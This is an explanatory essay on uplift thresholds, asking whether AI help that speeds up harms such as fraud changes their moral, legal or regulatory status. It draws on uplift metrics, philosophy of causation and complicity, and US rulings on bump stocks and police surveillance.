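# Uplift thresholds: when AI help that speeds up a harmful activity changes its moral, legal or regulatory status

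## What uplift means and why speed raises its own question

Uplift is how much AI help increases a person's ability to do something, compared with the means they already have. In AI safety and governance, the term usually applies to harmful activities, from fraud to making weapons. An uplift threshold is the amount of uplift at which a duty, safeguard or restriction begins to apply. Some AI help lets a person cause a harm they couldn't cause before, while other help only makes a harm they could already cause quicker or cheaper. People disagree about whether the second kind should change how we judge the act, the person who commits it or the company that supplied the system.

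A hypothetical fraudster writes to strangers, poses as a lawyer holding an inheritance in their name, and asks for a fee to release it. By hand he writes 20 convincing letters a day. With an AI system he writes 2,000 that are equally convincing. Every letter is an attempt at fraud, whichever way he produces it. He learned nothing new from the system, and each victim loses the same fee as before, so it is not obvious what has changed apart from the number of letters.

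The FBI warned in December 2024 that criminals were using generative AI to write messages faster and so reach more people (*Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*). OpenAI reported a similar pattern in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The people behind the accounts it banned kept fitting AI into their existing workflows, and in the hacking cases it found no evidence that its models had given anyone novel offensive capabilities. OpenAI has an interest in that finding and cannot see what happens off its own platform. The finding also dates from October 2025, and by March 2026 INTERPOL (2026) was warning of AI systems that can plan and carry out a whole fraud campaign on their own.

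### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Organisations use the word "uplift" for different quantities. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper on trials that measure how AI access affects human performance, lists the conflicting uses. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, count any rise in human performance as uplift. The UK government's AI safety institute uses the term in relation to bad actors and real-world harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, but has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next. This differs from the other uses because a model can improve a great deal without giving its users anything they could not already get elsewhere.

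A more exact definition comes from Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, who write of "harmful capability uplift": the extra ability to cause harm that a user gains from a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) over what conventional tools already allow. They measure it as a ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A value of 1 means the AI system added nothing, and a value of 5 means the person did five times as well with it. If the fraudster's performance is measured in letters per day, U is 2,000 ÷ 20, or 100.

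*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a different ratio. It defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the expected probability at baseline. If each letter counts as an attack, the fraudster's efficacy uplift is exactly 1, because the letters are no more persuasive than before. The same help is therefore a hundredfold uplift on one measure and no uplift on the other. Anyone who writes a threshold must first choose between such measures, and that choice largely determines whether speed counts.

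Uplift is measured against a baseline, which is the situation without the AI system. In the baseline Vaccaro and colleagues propose, people can still use search engines, public documents and ordinary software. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a baseline of attackers who make negligible or no use of AI. The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured uplift. If a free AI model already lets the fraudster write 1,900 letters a day, a new one that lets him write 2,000 has an uplift of about 1.05 over the free model and 100 over writing by hand.

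Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds beyond the chosen baseline. It differs from uplift because ability alone harms nobody. A hundredfold uplift for someone who would never commit fraud adds no risk, while a small uplift for ten thousand active fraudsters may add a lot. The size of an uplift also doesn't measure how bad the harm is. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect a safety trial should be able to detect. A hundredfold uplift in fraud is far above that, yet most people would worry more about a twofold uplift in making a biological weapon.

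A threshold needs a number or at least a clear description, but some have neither. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down a company for setting its threshold at "material uplift" without defining "material".

### Acceleration and enablement

Acceleration is help that makes an activity faster or cheaper for someone who could already do it, as in the fraudster's case. Enablement is help that lets someone do what they otherwise could not. An example would be AI help that lets a person with no scientific training complete laboratory work that had been beyond them.

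Vaccaro and colleagues divide by a person's unaided performance to calculate uplift, U, so U is infinite when that performance is zero. They treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the system has turned someone incapable into a real threat, and they want these cases to get the closest scrutiny. The fraudster would not trigger the flag even if he raised his output to two million letters a day, because he could already write some without help.

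The line between accelerating a task and enabling it is blurry, because a large enough speedup can do both. Take a task that would take one person 30 years. It is possible in principle, but hardly anyone will give 30 years to a crime, and many who tried would lose interest, run out of money or get caught. An AI system that cuts the work to a month makes the task 360 times faster, which is acceleration by definition. In practice it also enables the task, because a person who would never have finished it now can.

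Whether the same help is flagged depends on how the evaluator words the test. If the test measures speed, U is 360. If it instead sets a one-year deadline and measures whether the person finishes, U is infinite, because unaided performance is zero.

Help that supplies missing knowledge can also be described as help that saves time. The novice in the laboratory lacked knowledge that people acquire slowly, by taking degrees and working under experts. Over ten years, the AI system only saved him the time of an education. Vaccaro and colleagues separate help that supplies missing information from help that speeds up what a person could do more slowly, and they ask researchers to find out which of the two produces a given result. The answer would help explain how the help works, but it would not determine which side of the line a case falls on, because people can often acquire missing information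 if they have enough time.

Whether AI help enables a task or only speeds it up also depends on who receives the help. Thirty people might finish the 30-year task in one year if the work divides well, so a government or a large criminal group could have done it without AI. The AI system saves such a group wages, but it makes the task feasible for a person working alone. A rule that attaches duties only to enablement therefore has to specify a kind of person and a length of time, or two honest evaluators can classify the same system differently.

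Vaccaro and colleagues avoid part of the problem by proposing that regulators start a review when the uplift ratio passes a set value or when a model shows abilities of a new kind. A large enough acceleration would then trigger a review even if nobody calls it enablement. They leave the value for regulators to set.

### What speed changes

AI help can change how long a harmful activity takes, how much it costs, how many people can do it, and how likely it is to succeed. A change in speed often changes the other three.

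Suppose the fraudster works an eight-hour day, and a letter takes him 24 minutes by hand or about 14 seconds with the AI system. If he values his time at $20 an hour, the cost of a letter falls from $8 to 8 cents, so it becomes worth writing to people who weren't worth the effort before. More people can also take up the fraud. Someone with a job and one free hour in the evening could write only two or three letters by hand, which is hardly worth doing, but can write 250 with the AI system. If one letter in a thousand succeeds, the full-time fraudster's chance of getting at least one victim on a given day rises from 2 percent with 20 letters to about 86 percent with 2,000.

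Real AI systems also help in ways that have little to do with speed. The FBI noted that they translate for criminals who write to victims in a foreign language and correct mistakes that might have made a reader suspicious. This help makes each letter more likely to work and lets people who could not have written it themselves commit the crime.

The claim about numbers of people is common in discussions of hacking. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported OpenAI's warning that its coming models might reach a high level of hacking ability, and Axios took this to mean that many more people could carry out attacks. The evidence was that scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in breaking into practice systems, rose from 27 to 76 percent within a few months. These scores measure what a model can do, and estimating how many people will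 use it for attacks requires a further inference.

The success rate may even fall as more people make attempts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates the money lost to AI-enabled attacks, assumes that AI draws less skilled people into the most demanding kinds of intrusion and that most of them fail. Their attempts succeed less often than those of established attackers. For easier attacks, the paper assumes that both the number of attempts and the success rate rise. Nobody has observed these modelling assumptions directly, but they are a reason to assess the four quantities separately before multiplying them to estimate expected harm.

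### The user, the supplier and the tool

The fraudster's case raises three questions that people often confuse: whether his act is worse because he used an AI system, whether the company that supplied the system shares responsibility for the fraud, and whether government should regulate the system.

The answers can differ. One might hold that the fraudster does a greater wrong with 2,000 letters than with 20 and still think the supplier blameless, because it sold a general writing tool and did not know how he was using it. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, which may be innocent or part of a crime depending on context that the company often cannot see. The supplier's responsibility depends heavily on what it knew and intended, and may depend little on how much time the tool saved. Regulation is different because legislators consider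 all users at once. They can, for example, require pharmacists to keep certain drugs behind the counter without calling any pharmacist an accomplice.

AI companies have begun to restrict their own tools to guard against the gravest dangers. They do this through safety frameworks, which are published policies on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body, traces these frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published the first two. More than a dozen companies have followed. The frameworks usually require a company to add safeguards or hold a model back if the model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a described level of ability. Some frontier AI laws now require developers to publish a framework.

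The fraudster would probably trigger none of this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks suit dangers that are severe, credible and sudden or irreversible, where AI adds more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools". By severe it means many casualties or damage in the tens of billions of dollars. Ordinary fraud adds up to such sums, but across many separate cases. PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* puts the losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025 at $20.877 billion, from just over a million complaints.

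Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about 4 percent of the money lost. That share could be too high or too low as an estimate of AI's effect, since victims often cannot tell whether AI wrote a message, and a fraud that used AI might have worked without it.

### Neutral tools and slow worlds

One position holds that the act matters and the tool is neutral. Fraud is the same act whether someone commits it by hand, by telegram or by chatbot, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) points out that swindlers were using letters and telegrams in the nineteenth century. The FBI came close to this position when it wrote that making or distributing synthetic content is "not inherently illegal", though criminals may use it to commit crimes. On this view the law needs no special rule for speed, because a court can count 2,000 letters as 2,000 attempts. Restricting the tool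 would also affect honest users, including those who use it for protection. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others were using it to run them, though the company was assessing its own product.

The opposing view is that the rules date from a time when slowness limited harm. Nobody capped the number of fraudulent letters because a person could write only so many in a day. Police forces hired enough staff to match the number of crimes people could commit by hand, and a court can count an offender's letters only if the police have caught the offender. Without that limit on speed, the same rules permit far more harm than the people who wrote them expected. INTERPOL refers to "the industrialization of fraud" and says AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, but its press release does not explain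 how it reached the figure.

Both sides need to know whether slowness was what limited the harm. OpenAI's 2026 report describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which an AI chatbot posed as a fake dating agency's receptionist before human workers using ChatGPT took over. What the scammers typed suggests that they may have been handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. Yet its investigators thought that paid advertising had done much to attract targets, and that AI-written content on its own had not been decisive in the operations they examined. The invented fraudster faces the same difficulty, since he needs 2,000 addresses a day and somebody to answer the replies. If he can find only 20 addresses, the AI system saves him time but doesn't help him reach more people.

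## Whether hastening a harm counts as causing it

When the fraudster has only 20 addresses, it is not obvious whether the AI system's help causes a harm or only brings it forward. Philosophers have argued about the general question for decades, mostly using examples of fires, falling stones and hangings.

A burglary is a simpler test case than the fraud. Suppose a burglar reaches the back door of an empty house at midnight. His own tools would get him inside at 12:20, but an acquaintance has lent him a better one, which gets him inside at 12:02. Nobody passes the house in that half hour, and he takes the same jewellery he would have taken 18 minutes later. Did the tool cause the burglary, and is the acquaintance to blame for it?

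### Events that would have happened anyway

On the counterfactual account of causation, an event is a cause of whatever would not have happened without it. In its simplest form:

c caused e if and only if, had c not occurred, e would not have occurred.

The counterfactual theory of causation goes back to David Hume and became popular after David Lewis published his version in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), decades of discussion have cast doubt on any simple form of it.

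Without the better tool the burglar would still have got in, so on the simple account the tool did not cause the burglary. But by the same reasoning, nothing ever causes a death. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) considers the hanging of the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly, who would have died sooner or later anyway. Lewis replies that without the hanging Kelly would have died a different death, and the death he actually died would never have occurred.

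This reply depends on what counts as the same event. Bennett (1987), in *Event-causation*, imagines that he falls at midnight and breaks a lamp that would have broken within the year anyway. If any breaking of that lamp counts as the same event, his fall did not cause it, which is absurd. The event must therefore involve more than the lamp's being destroyed.

Philosophers call an event fragile if a small change in its time or manner would have made it a different event, and robust if it would still have been the same event. For example, a burglar using an AI tool might break in at 12:02 instead of 12:20. The tool caused the burglary if the burglary is fragile, since the one at 12:02 would not have occurred without the tool, but not if it is robust, since the same burglary would have occurred at 12:20.

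People don't usually treat events as fragile. Lewis once postponed a seminar talk from October to December instead of cancelling it, because he wanted that very talk to take place. If a talk delayed by two months is still the same talk, it seems odd to say that a burglary delayed by 18 minutes is a different burglary. Lewis thought that no fact settles how long a delay must be to make an event a different one: "We just haven't made up our minds."

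Fragility also makes too many things count as causes. A poison may work more slowly on a full stomach, so if the victim's death is fragile, his dinner is one of its causes, as is anything else that changed the time of death by even a second.

### The April rain and the June fire

In Bennett's best-known example, heavy rain falls on a forest in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and in June lightning starts a fire. Without the April rain, the forest would have burned in May. Another philosopher, Lawrence Lombard, had argued in 1986 that an event's time is essential to it, so a fire in May would have been a different fire. On this view, the June fire would not have occurred without the rain, so the counterfactual account implies that the rain caused it. Bennett found this unacceptable because he thought no theory should persuade anyone that delaying a forest's burning, even by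 a minute, is causing a forest fire.

People tend to count hastening an event as causing it, but not delaying it, a difference Bennett calls the asymmetry fact. For example, they say that lightning caused a fire without first asking whether the forest would have burned later anyway. Bennett offers a test of the asymmetry. Someone tells you that his movement affected when a stone fell from a wall, and asks you to guess whether informed observers would say he caused the fall. You have no basis for a guess. If he adds that the stone would otherwise have fallen later, you will probably guess that they would, and if he adds that it would have fallen earlier, that they wouldn't.

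Bennett thinks the asymmetry between hastening and delaying is part of what "cause" means. On his proposal, to cause a fire is to bring it about that something burns at a certain time "rather than later or never". The better tool then counts as a cause of the burglary, because it got the burglar in at 12:02 rather than later, but a neighbour who delayed him with ten minutes of small talk would not. Since the formula covers both "later" and "never", the tool counts as a cause whether it accelerated the burglary or enabled it.

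The asymmetry is a serious problem for the counterfactual account, as Bennett shows with a pebble on a wall that is being demolished. In one possible world, he kicks the pebble off just before the wrecker's ball reaches it. In another, somebody pushes him, the kick misses, and the ball knocks the pebble off a few seconds later. Everyone agrees that the kick caused the earlier fall. Since the pebble would have fallen anyway, under the counterfactual account this is true only if the later fall is a different event. Everyone also agrees that the push did not cause the later fall. Under the account, this means that the same fall would have occurred without the push, so the earlier and later falls must be the same event, which contradicts the first conclusion.

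One possible defence of the account is that delayers really are causes, and calling them causes only sounds misleading. Suppose a nurse's therapy postpones a patient's stroke by a month. Perhaps her therapy did cause the stroke, and people resist saying so only because it suggests that she did something bad. Bennett asks why it would suggest that if "caused" meant only "affected the timing of". It might if most things that affect an event's timing bring it forward, but he says that this is plainly false.

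Penelope Mackie offered another explanation in 1992, which Lewis cites. A delayer usually works by preventing an earlier version of the event, as the rain prevented a fire in May. People tend to assume that whatever prevented the fire cannot also have caused it, so they call the rain a preventer and not a cause. This mistake does not arise with hasteners. Mackie leaned towards the view that delayers are always causes, although it is odd to call them that.

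Lombard's *Causes, enablers, and the counterfactual analysis* (1990) draws on the distinction between causing an event and enabling it. The April rain enabled the forest fire by keeping the forest standing until the lightning struck in June. Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction. In an example from *Causes, enablers, and the law*, Mary throws a lighted cigarette into a bush and Laura throws petrol on it. The cigarette is the enabling condition because there would have been no fire without it, and the petrol is the cause because, given the cigarette, it was sufficient for the fire. The burglar's better tool did not enable the burglary in this sense, because it was necessary only for getting in by 12:02 and not for the burglary itself.

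The asymmetry has exceptions, as Bennett acknowledges. He describes a patient with a blood clot that would have killed him within ten minutes. A massage dislodges the clot but starts another process that kills him two hours later, so the massage both delays his death and causes it. Hastening an event doesn't always count as causing it, either. If a tailwind brings a train into the station ten seconds early, people would say that the wind caused the train to arrive early, but few would say that it caused the train to arrive.

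The title of Carolina Sartorio's 2006 paper, *On Causing Something to Happen in a Certain Way Without Causing It*, describes this kind of case. The better tool might be like the wind, causing the burglary to happen quickly without causing it to happen. But the burglar used the tool to get through the door, so it contributed far more than the wind did. Judgements about hasteners seem to depend partly on whether the hastener was the means by which the event happened.

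### Causation as influence

Lewis's final theory removes the asymmetry between hasteners and delayers. L. A. Paul had proposed that an event depends on a cause if, without the cause, it would not have occurred at all or would have occurred later. This counts hasteners as causes but not delayers. Lewis wanted to include delayers, so he changed "later" to "at a different time". He then added differences in how the event occurs, because he saw no reason to treat time as special.

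Lewis's resulting theory defines causation in terms of influence. One event influences another if changing the first in a range of ways would have changed whether, when or how the second occurred. Lewis compares this to finding out how a strange machine works by wiggling one part and watching what else wiggles. One event causes another if a chain of such influence runs from the first to the second.

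In his standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through where the bottle was. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but her throw, not Billy's, caused it to break. If she had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the neck, the bottle would have broken differently, while the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference.

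The burglar's own tools, still in his bag, correspond to Billy's rock. The break-in would have gone exactly as it did if they had been better or worse, but it would have been slower or noisier if the lent tool had been. So the lent tool is a cause, even though the burglar had a backup.

Lewis accepts that people or events that delay a harm can also be among its causes. Doctors treated Kelly's wounds so that he would live long enough to hang, and Lewis counts the doctors, the judge and the hangman as joint causes of his death. He also accepts, with some ambivalence about such cases, that the rain in Bennett's example caused the fire, because it caused the forest to be unburnt in June, which in turn caused the fire. On his view, the neighbour who chatted at the gate could also be a cause of the burglary, because the conversation affected when the burglary happened.

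Influence comes in degrees, so one thing can be much more of a cause than another. The theory therefore counts many things as causes, but it also implies that knowing something was a cause tells us little about how much it mattered. Hitchcock (2003) goes further in *Of Humean Bondage*, arguing that there are many causal relations. If he is right, the question of whether the tool was "the cause" may have no single answer.

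Bennett and Lewis disagree about the rain, but both count the lent tool as a cause. Someone who denies that it was a cause has to use the simple counterfactual test and also treat the burglary as the same event whether it happens at 12:02 or 12:20. A supplier who says the crime would have happened anyway usually assumes both without arguing for either.

### Shortening a life

Courts cannot treat "he would have died anyway" as a defence to homicide, because it is true of every victim. In the English case *R v Dyson* (1908), Dyson had injured his young child in November 1906 and again in December 1907, and the child died of meningitis in March 1908. English law at the time did not allow a homicide conviction when the victim died more than a year and a day after the injury. The appeal court quashed Dyson's conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that they could convict on the basis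 of the 1906 injuries. But the court also said that the jury could have considered whether the 1907 injuries hastened the death. If those injuries had, it would not have been a defence that the child was already ill and would have died soon.

In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered a statute that sets a 20-year minimum sentence for a drug dealer when death "results from" the use of the drug. Joshua Banka had died after taking several drugs, including heroin bought from Marcus Burrage. Medical experts said the heroin contributed to his death but could not say he would have lived without it. The Court held that contribution was not enough. The prosecution had to prove but-for causation, meaning that the death would not have happened without the drug, unless the drug would have been sufficient to kill by itself.

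The two decisions are compatible. Poisoning a dying man and shortening his life by a month is a but-for cause of his death if the test concerns his death at the time it occurred. In *Burrage* the prosecution could not show that the result would have been different without the heroin. The justices were interpreting a single statute, and they did not have to decide whether a drug that brought an inevitable death forward by an hour would satisfy it.

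Homicide also suggests why hastening matters more in some cases than in others. A murder victim loses time, so a person who takes a month of someone's life has done serious harm even if the victim was dying. The burglar's victim loses her jewellery 18 minutes sooner than she would have anyway. The tool can be a cause of both the burglary and its timing and still leave her hardly any worse off.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

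The acquaintance may accept that his tool was a cause and still say he did nothing wrong, because refusing would have made no difference. Jonathan Glover and M. J. Scott-Taggart debated this argument in a 1975 symposium, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of Glover's examples, a scientist considering a job developing chemical and biological weapons reasons that if he refuses, someone else will do the same work.

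Glover, who judged acts largely by their outcomes, took the argument seriously but thought that people use it too freely. It is often false because a refusal can have side effects, such as encouraging others to refuse. At other times, the person makes a difference too small to notice and wrongly counts it as zero. Glover imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each plainly harms somebody. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can tell the difference that any one bandit makes, but everyone still goes hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager.

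This works for the bandits because their small thefts add up to the whole loss. The acquaintance's help didn't add to the householder's loss, since she would have lost all her jewellery even without it.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit addresses some cases in which one person's act makes no difference to the outcome. In one, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. To exclude bystanders, he limits the set to the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Here that group is both gunmen, because the victim would still have died if just one of them had held his fire.

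Parfit's reply does not cover the acquaintance. If the acquaintance had refused to help, the burglary would still have gone ahead, but at 12:20. The burglar could have prevented it by staying at home, so he alone is the smallest group that could have done so. Parfit's test identifies people who jointly harm someone, and it was not designed for a helper whose help the wrongdoer could do without.

None of this excuses the burglar. Lewis discusses a case from Harry Frankfurt in which a neuroscientist stands ready to take control of Jones if he is about to do anything she doesn't want. Jones does what she wants on his own, so she never steps in. He would have behaved the same way whatever he decided, but he is still responsible because his own decision produced the act. The acquaintance is likewise responsible for lending the tool. Whether he shares the blame for the burglary is a question about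 complicity.

### Whether a helper must make a difference

Many lawyers are reluctant to say that one person caused another's free choice, such as a burglar's decision to break in. Sanford Kadish argues in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985) that this is why the law needs a separate doctrine of complicity. An accomplice's liability derives from the crime of the person he helped, rather than from causing that crime in the way a spark causes a fire.

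On Kadish's account, help counts if it could have contributed to what the other person did. The prosecution does not have to prove that the crime would have failed without the help, because human choices are too uncertain for that. If the acquaintance lent the tool to help with the burglary, he is an accomplice, even though the burglar had a 20-minute alternative. If the tool got lost on the way and the burglar never knew about it, it could not have contributed, and the acquaintance only tried to help. In *State v. Tally* (1894), an Alabama court similarly found it enough that the help made a killing easier.

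John Gardner disagrees about causation. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), he argues that accomplices make a causal difference through the person they help. The acquaintance affects what the burglar does, which in turn affects the householder. He can make this difference even if the burglary would have happened without him. The eighteen minutes changed how and when the burglar committed it, and the acquaintance cannot say that he had no part in it just because the burglar had another way in.

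Christopher Kutz rejects the requirement altogether in *Complicity* (2000). His main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which more than a thousand aircraft took part. The city would still have burned if one crew had stayed at home, so a rule that holds people accountable only for the difference they made would excuse almost everyone. Kutz proposes instead that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally do their part in the shared act, whatever difference they make. If the acquaintance planned the burglary with the burglar and supplied the tool as his part, he is accountable for the whole burglary, even if the burglar never used the tool. The principle does not apply to him if he lent the tool to a neighbour who seemed to be repairing a door, because they shared no plan.

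Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), take a position between these. They had in mind people such as aid workers in the Rwandan refugee camps of the 1990s, whose supplies also sustained the killers who had fled there. They hold that complicity requires a contribution that was at least potentially essential to the wrong. The lent tool meets this condition because the burglar would have needed it if his own tools had broken. The degree of blame, in their view, depends on how bad the wrong was, how responsible the helper was for his own act, how much he contributed and whether he shared the wrongdoer's purpose. An acquaintance who knew about the plan but did not care whether it succeeded would deserve some blame, though less than a partner in it.

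These accounts differ most on help that the wrongdoer never used. If he did use the helper's tool, the helper is not excused under any of them merely because the crime would have happened anyway. What the helper knew and intended matters much more in these accounts than how much time the tool saved. Kutz's view is the most convincing for partners in a plan, because it explains why each is responsible for all of it. It explains much less about someone who sells to the public and shares no plan with any buyer. Views based on degrees of knowledge and contribution are more useful for that case.

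### Cause, blame and restriction

Whether something is a cause, whether someone is to blame and whether a thing is worth restricting are separate questions. Sartorio notes in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* that people cause many things they could not have foreseen and bear no responsibility for them. Suppose a hardware shop sold the better tool to a man who said he had locked himself out. On both Bennett's view and Lewis's, the tool was a cause of the burglary, but the shopkeeper did nothing wrong.

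Sartorio also argues that a person can be responsible for something he did not cause. A possible example is the partner in Kutz's case, whose tool stayed in the bag. His tool had no influence on the break-in in Lewis's sense, yet he may be fully to blame for it. Not everyone will accept this, and Sartorio (2009) warns in *Causation and ethics* that some moral arguments succeed only if certain disputes about causation are resolved in their favor.

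Suppose 1,000 people buy the tool in a year, and ten of them are burglars who would have got in anyway and who break into one house each. If the tool were banned, all ten burglaries would still happen, each 18 minutes later, and 990 locksmiths and locked-out householders would lose a useful tool. The ban would not be worthwhile, even if one burglar's partner deserved prison for lending him the tool. If the burglars used the time they saved to enter more houses, a ban might be worthwhile even if no shopkeeper had done anything wrong.

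The no-difference argument is also weaker against a rule than against one seller's refusal. A shopkeeper may be right that the burglar would buy the tool next door. A law covering both shops would stop him buying it at either, so whether the law makes a difference depends on what he can do with the tools he already has. AI companies reason like the single shopkeeper when they reserve the right to relax a safeguard if a competitor releases a similar model without one.

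## When a faster means changes the legal status of an act

A legislature that restricts a faster tool has to define how it differs from the slower one, either by limiting speed directly or by describing the mechanism that produces the speed. It can also leave the tool unrestricted and punish the extra harm. In American gun law, this choice can make the same device legal in one place and illegal in another.

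### Machine guns and the movement of a trigger

In October 2017 a gunman fired hundreds of rounds into a festival crowd in Las Vegas within a few minutes, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. He had fitted his semiautomatic rifles with bump stocks, accessories that use a rifle's recoil to help it fire faster. A semiautomatic rifle fires one shot each time the shooter works the trigger, and federal law restricts it far less than a machine gun. The federal firearms agency, ATF, had concluded more than ten times that a bump stock did not turn such a rifle into a machine gun. In 2018 it reversed itself and ordered owners to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in. Michael Cargill, a Texas gun shop owner, handed in two and sued.

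Since 1934, federal law has defined a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically, without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger". In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), six Supreme Court justices held that a rifle with a bump stock does not fit this definition. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion took "function" to mean the physical movement of the trigger that sets off a shot. With or without a bump stock, the trigger has to reset and move again before the next shot. Thomas wrote that the device does no more than "accelerate the rate of fire". He compared it to a very fast trigger finger, which does not turn a rifle into a machine gun. He added that the rifle does not fire "automatically" either, because the shooter has to keep pushing it forward with the other hand.

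Thomas focused on the mechanism because the statute defines a machine gun by its mechanism. Congress could have used rate of fire instead and chose not to. He also noted that a shooter can reach similar rates with an unmodified rifle by using a manual technique, and ATF agreed that this does not make the rifle a machine gun. The government objected that people could easily evade the ban under his reading. Thomas answered that the law still covered every traditional machine gun, and that a law is not useless just because it is narrower than one of its possible purposes.

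Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, read "function of the trigger" as referring to what the shooter does. A person with a bump stock pulls the trigger once and keeps up the pressure, and the rifle keeps firing, as a machine gun does. She noted that an ordinary person can fire about 60 rounds a minute with a semiautomatic rifle, and a professional sport shooter up to 180. With a bump stock, the rifle fires 400 to 800 rounds a minute, compared with 700 to 950 for the military's M16. The bump stock therefore makes an ordinary shooter about 7 to 13 times as fast.

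Sotomayor would have counted how many times the shooter must act to start the firing, while the majority counted the trigger's movements. Neither test depends on the rate of fire, so pulling the trigger very fast by hand would be lawful under both.

Justice Samuel Alito joined the majority, but he had little doubt that the Congress that wrote the definition would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. He thought the Las Vegas shooting strengthened the case for Congress to amend the law, which it was free to do, but did not alter the law's meaning. Senators introduced a bill to ban bump stocks after the ruling, but one senator blocked its quick passage, and it lapsed in January 2025.

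Trigger cranks show how little speed matters under the federal definition of a machine gun. A trigger crank clamps onto a semiautomatic gun and works the trigger repeatedly as the shooter turns a handle. Federal rulings treat the hand-turned version as lawful because each stroke of the trigger still fires one round. In 2004, however, ATF decided that a motor-driven crank makes the gun a machine gun. Someone turning the handle quickly might fire as fast as a slow motor would, but the person with the motor only has to press a switch. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2003 that another motorised device, started by a switch, was a machine gun.

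The federal definition of a machine gun depends on how many shots follow one operation of the trigger. A gun that fired two shots from one pull would be a machine gun, however slowly it fired them. This definition has the same weakness as a rule that restricts enablement and ignores acceleration, because a large enough acceleration can produce the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

Some states instead define the prohibited device by its effect. California prohibits "multiburst trigger activators", which include any manual or power-driven device designed to increase a semiautomatic gun's rate of fire. This includes the hand-turned crank. Florida's law, passed after the 2018 Parkland school shooting, covers devices that make a gun fire faster than a person could fire it unassisted. This sets an uplift threshold with a human baseline, but the law's wording doesn't specify whose speed counts.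 If the baseline is the fastest shooter, a device that raised an ordinary shooter's rate from 60 rounds a minute to 170 might escape that part of the law, since a professional can reach 180 unassisted.

The next dispute was over forced-reset triggers, replacement triggers that push themselves back into position after each shot so the shooter can fire again very quickly. ATF had classified them as machine guns. In July 2024 a federal court in Texas applied *Cargill* and held that two models were not, and ATF now tells owners that possessing those models does not violate federal law. The Department of Justice settled its litigation with the manufacturer, Rare Breed Triggers, in May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Forced-Reset Triggers*, the settlement does not prevent federal action against other manufacturers or resolve state enforcement, and Congress could still ban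 or permit the devices.

More than a dozen states sued in June 2025 because ATF had agreed to return triggers it had seized. They dropped the case on 23 April 2026, after ATF promised not to send the devices back into those states (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Protections Against Forced Reset Trigger Returns in California*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New Jersey v. Bondi*, the judge had indicated in 2025 that she was unlikely to find that the states had standing to sue. The same source notes that the triggers remain legal under state law in Vermont and Maine. Owning one of the two models can therefore be legal in Maine but illegal in California, even though the trigger fires equally fast in both states.

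### Slow policing as a safeguard

Judges have given speed and cost more weight when police use the faster tool. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. Following a car along a public road is not a search, because anyone on the road can see the car. The Supreme Court has had to decide whether this is still true when police use a device to track the car.

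In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers tailed a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin using a beeper, a radio transmitter hidden in its cargo. The Court held that this was not a search because the car was in plain view throughout. When the defendant warned that such a ruling would let police watch any citizen, the Court replied that different constitutional principles might apply if technology made more sweeping surveillance possible.

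Six years later the Court dealt with a related problem under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists asked the FBI for its summary of one man's criminal record. Much of the information was already public in courthouses and police stations, but the Court held that releasing the summary would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. Without the summary, anyone who wanted the facts had to search for them place by place, and the Court thought this "practical obscurity" was worth protecting. The decision treated information differently because a computer had made it easy to collect, though it interpreted a statute and so set no constitutional rule.

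In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a car and recorded its movements for 28 days. The Court ruled against the government because the officers had physically intruded on the car, but five justices also thought that such long-term tracking invaded the driver's privacy. Alito wrote that in the past such surveillance had been difficult and costly, so police rarely attempted it. Four weeks of constant surveillance would have taken a large team of agents and several vehicles.

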